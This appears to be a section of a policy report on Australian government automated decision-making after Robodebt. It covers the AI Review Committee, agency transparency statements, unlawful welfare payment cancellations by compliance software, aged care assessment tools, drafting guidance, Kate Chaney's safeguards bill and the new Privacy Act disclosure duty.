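The gap exists because the government divided the work between two bodies. The Attorney-General's Department handles ADM because recommendation 17.1 called for changes to the law, while the DTA handles AI as part of its role in digital standards. The two have moved at different speeds. A machine-learning model that recommends which debts to investigate now falls under a compulsory policy that requires an owner, a register and an impact assessment, but a fixed formula that calculates the debts, like most federal ADM, is still subject only to general law and the Ombudsman's voluntary guide.

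### The AI Review Committee and the body in recommendation 17.2

On 22 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee, the closest thing the policy has to an outside check on agencies. It presented the committee as part of the government's AI Plan for the Australian Public Service and did not mention the Royal Commission, so any claim that the committee stems from the Commission's recommendation 17.2 is an inference. The committee's design also differs considerably from what the Commission recommended.

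| | Body described in recommendation 17.2 | AI Review Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Not specified; a new body or an existing one | Six senior government officials, with the DTA's chief executive as chair |
| Powers | To monitor and audit | To give non-binding advice |
| Systems | Automated decision-making | New AI uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, or that the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel |
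| Timing | No limit stated | Before deployment, or after a serious incident once the agency has finished its own response |
| Questions | Technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability for clients | Whether the proposed controls, safeguards and governance are appropriate |

The committee is only partly independent. One member, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind, comes from an independent regulator, and another runs the government's AI Safety Institute. But the chair heads the agency that wrote the policy, and the Chief Data Officer of the tax office, which uses ADM, is also a member. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* reported that all the members would come from within the public service. The New South Wales committee, by contrast, includes independent experts, and agencies must submit any AI system rated as a high or critical risk, according to Digital NSW's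 *AI Review Committee*. Its advice, like the federal committee's, is not binding.

Agencies also have considerable control over which systems reach the federal committee. Review depends mainly on the residual risk, which is the rating after the agency has taken its own safeguards into account. An agency could begin with a high rating, add a human sign-off, lower the rating to medium and avoid review. The DTA would still be told about the system, because a separate reporting duty depends on the initial rating, but notification involves much less scrutiny than an audit.

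The rule on incidents would have worked especially badly for Robodebt. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* states that these reviews are meant to learn lessons after an agency has responded. Human Services responded to its tribunal defeats one case at a time and kept using the same method. A committee that waited for the department to finish responding would have been poorly placed to stop the scheme, though it could have helped improve later systems.

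Some observers had expected more. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* listed an auditing body among the reforms the government had accepted, but the government had only promised to consider one.

### What agencies tell the public

Under version 1.1, a transparency statement had to cover how the agency complied with the policy, monitored its AI systems and protected the public from harm. Version 2.0 keeps this duty and requires agencies to update the statement at least once a year. A statement describes the agency's general approach, so it can satisfy the policy without explaining any particular decision.

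The Australian National University's School of Cybernetics runs a tracker that compares agencies' statements and logs changes to them. It labels passages that repeat template language or appear in other agencies' statements. It marks template language in the statements of the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of Finance, and passages in the DTA's statement that another agency also uses. Some overlap is expected because agencies follow the same policy, so shared wording does not prove poor disclosure. However, readers must look past the common commitments to find what an agency actually does.

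Some statements contain such detail. The DTA says it plans to use AI in evaluating applications to a supplier panel, and the Attorney-General's Department lists tasks such as classifying documents and analysing sentiment in large data sets. The tracker's log also shows agencies revising their statements. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages government debt, revised its statement in June 2026.

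In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and freedom of information, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use ADM, whether or not it involved AI. It found that authority in 64 statutes, more than the 46 instances the Attorney-General's Department had counted a year earlier, and the review does not reconcile the figures. Its staff read each agency's published plans and AI transparency statement and ran keyword searches to see whether a member of the public could find out through a simple search if the agency used ADM. They then looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reports, but did not ask the agencies.

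| What the agency published | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that it uses ADM in decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Referred to ADM without confirming that it uses it | 9 | 39% |
| Did not mention ADM | 10 | 43% |
| Published a policy or guidelines on ADM | 0 | 0% |

The 17 per cent is easy to misread because an agency with permission to automate may not do so. The reviewers found no sign of use at nine of the ten silent agencies. A fairer comparison includes only the seven agencies with some sign of use, of which four disclosed it. The other three are those for which the review's detailed results show outside evidence, although its main text counts only two agencies that probably use ADM without disclosing it. Four of seven is still a poor result, and none of the four clearly explained how the systems worked in practice.

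Services Australia, the agency that ran Robodebt, was one of the four. It has a web page on automation and AI, describes three broad types of automation, and tells people in its privacy notices when a service uses or may use ADM. It now discloses more than most agencies, but still falls short of the explanation and expert scrutiny that recommendation 17.1 called for.

One regulator said in its transparency statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The reviewers found elsewhere that it used ADM to calculate fees in its online portal, which its website did not disclose. Both can be true if the fee calculator is not AI, but someone who read only the transparency statement could easily conclude that the regulator made no decisions by computer alone.

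The Commissioner's four recommendations address this directly:

1. Agencies with authority to use ADM should publish the law that grants it and say whether they use it.
2. They should state which types of ADM they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.
3. They should list the decisions involved and give examples that are easy to understand.
4. They should publish their policies on when and how they use ADM.

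The review cites Robodebt as a reason for openness and quotes the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1 in full. It also relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which already requires agencies to publish "operational information", including the rules and practices they use in decisions affecting the public. The Commissioner considers that this includes the use of ADM, and the office promised to say so in its guidelines.

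Section 10 of that Act bars an agency from disadvantaging someone by applying an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. A Robodebt recipient might have argued that they would have found their payslips if they had known that not responding would lead to averaging. This argument would not have helped someone who no longer had their payslips, but it shows why publishing the rule matters before a decision as well as on appeal.

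### Trust and the push to adopt AI

The DTA's reasons for openness have changed in emphasis. In the introduction to version 1.1, the DTA said that public trust in AI and in the government's use of it was low, called this "a handbrake on adoption", and reported that the public expected government to set an example. The introduction to version 2.0 omits the admission about low trust, and the DTA's *Policy aims* puts faster adoption first and stronger public trust second.

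Some evidence suggests that disclosure would build trust, but it is indirect. The Information Commissioner cites the public service's *Trust in Public Services* report for 2025, in which people whose trust had risen commonly mentioned greater transparency and communication. Their answers are about public services in general, so they do not show how people would react to learning that a computer had decided their case, or whether a published rule would reassure them if the rule was wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

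## Later failures of automated decisions and the attempts to legislate (August 2025 to December 2026)

In August 2025, two years after Holmes reported, the Ombudsman found that Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had unlawfully cancelled the welfare payments of 964 people. As in Robodebt, a computer had applied a fixed rule that did not match the Act. This time the rule had originally been correct, but the two agencies did not update the system when Parliament changed the law.

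### The discretion the computer skipped

The cancellations took place under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since July 2018 has penalised unemployed people who miss "mutual obligations" such as job applications and appointments. DEWR writes the policy, and Services Australia applies the heavier penalties. People get a demerit for each task they miss without a valid reason. A person enters the "penalty zone" after five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet the requirements. The first failure in that zone costs one week's payment, and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

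Before 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required officials to impose these penalties on anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. From that date, officials "may" impose a penalty rather than "must", and they also have to consider whether it is appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

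The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone making the decision that the amendment had added.

The figure of 964 covers April 2022 to July 2024. Some of those people might still have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. After DEWR paused this kind of cancellation, the system wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section.

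DEWR had meant the amendment to support its existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the department's lawyers understood the automated process, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" in April 2021 and said it was "critically important" to meet. By the time the government introduced the bill on 27 May, Services Australia had apparently accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change in practice.

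Routine testing did not catch the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not satisfy the Ombudsman that it also tested the software against the Act. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions the legislation did not support, but the agency assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. The error was discovered by chance, while outside lawyers were advising DEWR on something else.

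| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |

The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted once it had the draft advice in March. By waiting, DEWR appeared to have passed to job seekers the risk that it was wrong. Social Services had also continued to raise Robodebt debts after receiving unfavourable draft advice, though for much longer.

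The Royal Commission's work also had the unintended effect of delaying protections for job seekers. The 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility in employment services. The rules were still in draft when Holmes reported. DEWR then deferred them to keep them consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's work on ADM, which responded to recommendation 17.1. That work had produced no law by August 2025, so job seekers had neither set of protections. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR could have made its rules and revised them later.

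The Ombudsman made seven recommendations. DEWR should not resume these cancellations until its secretary was satisfied that they would comply with the law, and it should make the overdue protections. The other five, addressed to both agencies, were to:

- set out who checks automated systems when the government drafts legislation;
- train decision-makers in administrative law every year;
- test continually whether the system follows the law;
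- plan how to repair large-scale errors;
- correct faults faster and tell the Ombudsman about them promptly.

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR conceded that its decisions and software had not sufficiently reflected the legislation, and it began compensating people. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and DEWR accepted its recommendations in the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

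The software had problems beyond the one missing step. Deloitte reviewed it for DEWR and concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. The fixes for two earlier errors had also created a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people.

### The penalties return

On 19 October 2026 DEWR announced that cancellations would resume a week later. It said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Parliament has kept the penalties in the Act, so if officials now genuinely consider each person's circumstances, the department has fixed the defect the Ombudsman found in 2025.

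Welfare groups on DEWR's reference group for the scheme said the department had not shown that this would happen. In their joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they also warned that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. They put cancellations at more than 80,000 in the year before the pause. That total must include cancellations under other powers, because the Ombudsman's 964 cases cover more than two years. It indicates how many people the penalties can affect, but not how many of the decisions were unlawful.

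The penalties resumed on 26 October. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre claimed that the system could still cancel payments "without human oversight", and that the minister, Amanda Rishworth, had refused to say she was confident it was lawful. DEWR's reference to training implies that officials have some part in the process, but they also did before 2024.

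The Ombudsman's first recommendation left DEWR's secretary to decide when the system was fit to resume, so the department that had run the faulty system judged its own repairs. The auditing body proposed in the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.2 could have checked them independently.

### Assessment tools in aged care and disability support

In November 2025, the government made its Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory in aged care. The program uses a human assessor's findings to classify an older person, and the classification sets the person's funding. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, which assessors could not override. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. This figure does not give an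 error rate without the number of assessments and the outcomes of those reviews.

In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent federal MP, found that reviewers could reassess the person and re-enter the answers, but could not make the decision themselves. A review could take up to 90 days. She expected the same design in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. There, even the Administrative Review Tribunal could only order a new assessment and another run of the program. Her account relies on media reports because little public information existed about either tool.

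If the account is right, these tools remove most of the value of merits review. Someone could correct a wrong answer about how far they can walk, but could not challenge a formula that gives too little weight to walking. Robodebt's victims were better placed in this respect, because Carney and other tribunal members could and did reject income averaging.

The best argument for such tools is consistency. Two people with the same needs should receive the same support, and unrestricted overrides could bring back differences between assessors. Chaney accepts that the tools may improve consistency and efficiency. But an agency could protect consistency without forbidding overrides, by requiring written reasons for each one and checking for patterns.

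In April 2026 the Ombudsman's office confirmed it was investigating complaints about the aged care tool. The Senate then passed a bill, against the government's wishes, requiring the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not passed it by July. By September the government had offered a narrower remedy. Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, said it applied only to "clearly incorrect" results. That is a harder test to meet than the "correct or preferable" standard of merits review.

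The government's 2026 NDIS bill would give computers more authority by letting them make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making a judgement or forming a state of mind. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner quoted by iTnews, said an automated NDIS decision would also be harder to review. Santow and Sacher (2026) wanted the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight. The Ombudsman's guide recommends caution about automating discretion, but Parliament can still authorise it.

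### Instructions for drafting new laws

While the general law was still in preparation, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, told agencies what to include in any new permission to automate. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), dated 7 November, describes it as good practice for a law to require an agency to publish:

- which decisions a computer may make;
- how the agency ensures that a human could validly make the same decisions;
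- how it checks the quality of the system.

The agency should also tell each affected person that a computer made the decision. OPC expected the law to let a senior official replace a wrong decision with the correct or preferable one.

OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), dated 5 March, is shorter. It says OPC expects "transparency requirements and safeguards" but refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the details. Agencies must now consult that department before asking OPC to draft any permission for ADM. This gives the department more control over new bills, but outsiders can no longer read the expected safeguards in the note.

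Both versions require the law to name, by position, a human office-holder with ultimate responsibility for each automated decision. This is usually a minister or the head of an agency, and the law treats the computer's decision as that person's own. Although the rule calls for a human, both notes also allow an organisation with its own legal personality to fill the role.

Naming someone makes clear who must answer for a decision, but it does not require that person to look at it. Section 6A already treated automated social security decisions as the secretary's own, but this did not prevent Robodebt or the unlawful cancellations.

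The November note also contains a rare description of the government's planned general law. The Attorney-General's Department was "currently developing legislation" modelled on the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, a set of standard enforcement powers that apply only when another law activates them. A law of this type would give new schemes uniform safeguards. Older permissions such as section 6A would stay outside it until Parliament or a minister applied it to them, so the patchwork that the Royal Commission criticised could last for years.

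The March note omits that paragraph, but the government had not dropped the plan. In July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework for ADM in federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. iTnews reported that the framework aimed for "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions, but it reported no draft or timetable. The framework was still in development more than two and a half years after the government responded to the Royal Commission. In *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), Chaney welcomed the announcement but said the framework must be mandatory.

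### The Chaney bill

Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would apply to "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX's parliament-tracking site (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would regulate automation that other laws permit, without creating any new power to automate.

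The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, and a human would have to be able to override the result in high-risk uses. The bill covers rules-based systems as well as AI, which would close the main gap in the DTA's AI policy.

| Royal Commission | Chaney bill, as OPAX summarises it |
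|---|---|
| A clear path to review | Preserves avenues of review |
| Public disclosure of ADM, with a plain-language explanation | Public register of systems; notice and a meaningful explanation for each affected person |
| Business rules and algorithms available to independent experts | No such duty in the summary |
| A body to monitor and audit ADM | The Ombudsman would review and audit systems |

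Chaney's policy paper had proposed publishing details of how each system works, including its weights and test results, with as few exceptions as possible to protect commercial secrets or prevent people from gaming the system. In her survey of 761 people in Curtin, her electorate in Perth, nearly 65 per cent supported this, and nearly 85 per cent supported telling people when a computer had decided their case. The survey did not measure national opinion.

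Some of the case for the bill is overstated. Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations to introduce a legal framework and establish a monitoring body, when it had agreed only to consider them. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 agencies use ADM, but that is the number of agencies legally permitted to use it that the Information Commissioner's office examined. The Medical Republic's statement that there was "still no government commitment" to safeguards does not take account of the July announcement.

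The bill would have helped most directly in aged care, where assessors needed a power to override the tool. Its effect on the welfare cancellations is less certain. A ban on automating discretion would have covered them, but the agencies did not realise that they were bypassing a discretion. A risk assessment in 2018 would have found nothing wrong on this point, because the law had not yet changed. Regular audits by the Ombudsman would have had a better chance of finding the problem if the auditors had compared the software with the current Act.

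These cases largely support Carney's argument that the reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better than they prevent systemic harm. Notice, reasons and appeals help people who suspect a mistake, but few job seekers would have known that one word in section 42AF(2) had changed. In aged care, individual complaints did contribute to an investigation and a partial remedy, but only after months in which the tool's results were final. Because the reforms are weaker at preventing systemic harm, the Ombudsman's proposed audit power is the most important part of the bill.

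OPAX lists the bill as before Parliament as of 7 September, the day Chaney gave her second reading speech, and records no vote on it. Labor has a majority in the lower house, so the bill cannot pass there without government support.

### The Privacy Act duty

From 10 December 2026, a new transparency rule requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies and many businesses, to describe their use of ADM in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). The rule came from a separate review of the Privacy Act that reported in February 2023, five months before Holmes did, so it is not a result of recommendation 17.1.

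A decision counts if it meets three conditions:

- A computer program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

Decisions about eligibility for benefits and access to services can qualify, whether the result is good or bad for the person. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* adds that an effect may be more significant for a vulnerable person, such as someone in financial difficulty. The law refers to a "computer program", so it covers simple rules-based systems. Its second limb can also cover software that prepares a decision for an official to sign.

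The privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they play a substantial part in making. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, has had to work out how much detail this requires. In May 2026 its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) sought views on the scope of the duty, the form of disclosure and systems run by third parties.

The duty is to describe kinds of decisions in a general document, so it gives nobody a right to an explanation of their own case. An agency can comply without publishing its business rules, giving reasons for a decision or telling a person that a computer decided their claim.
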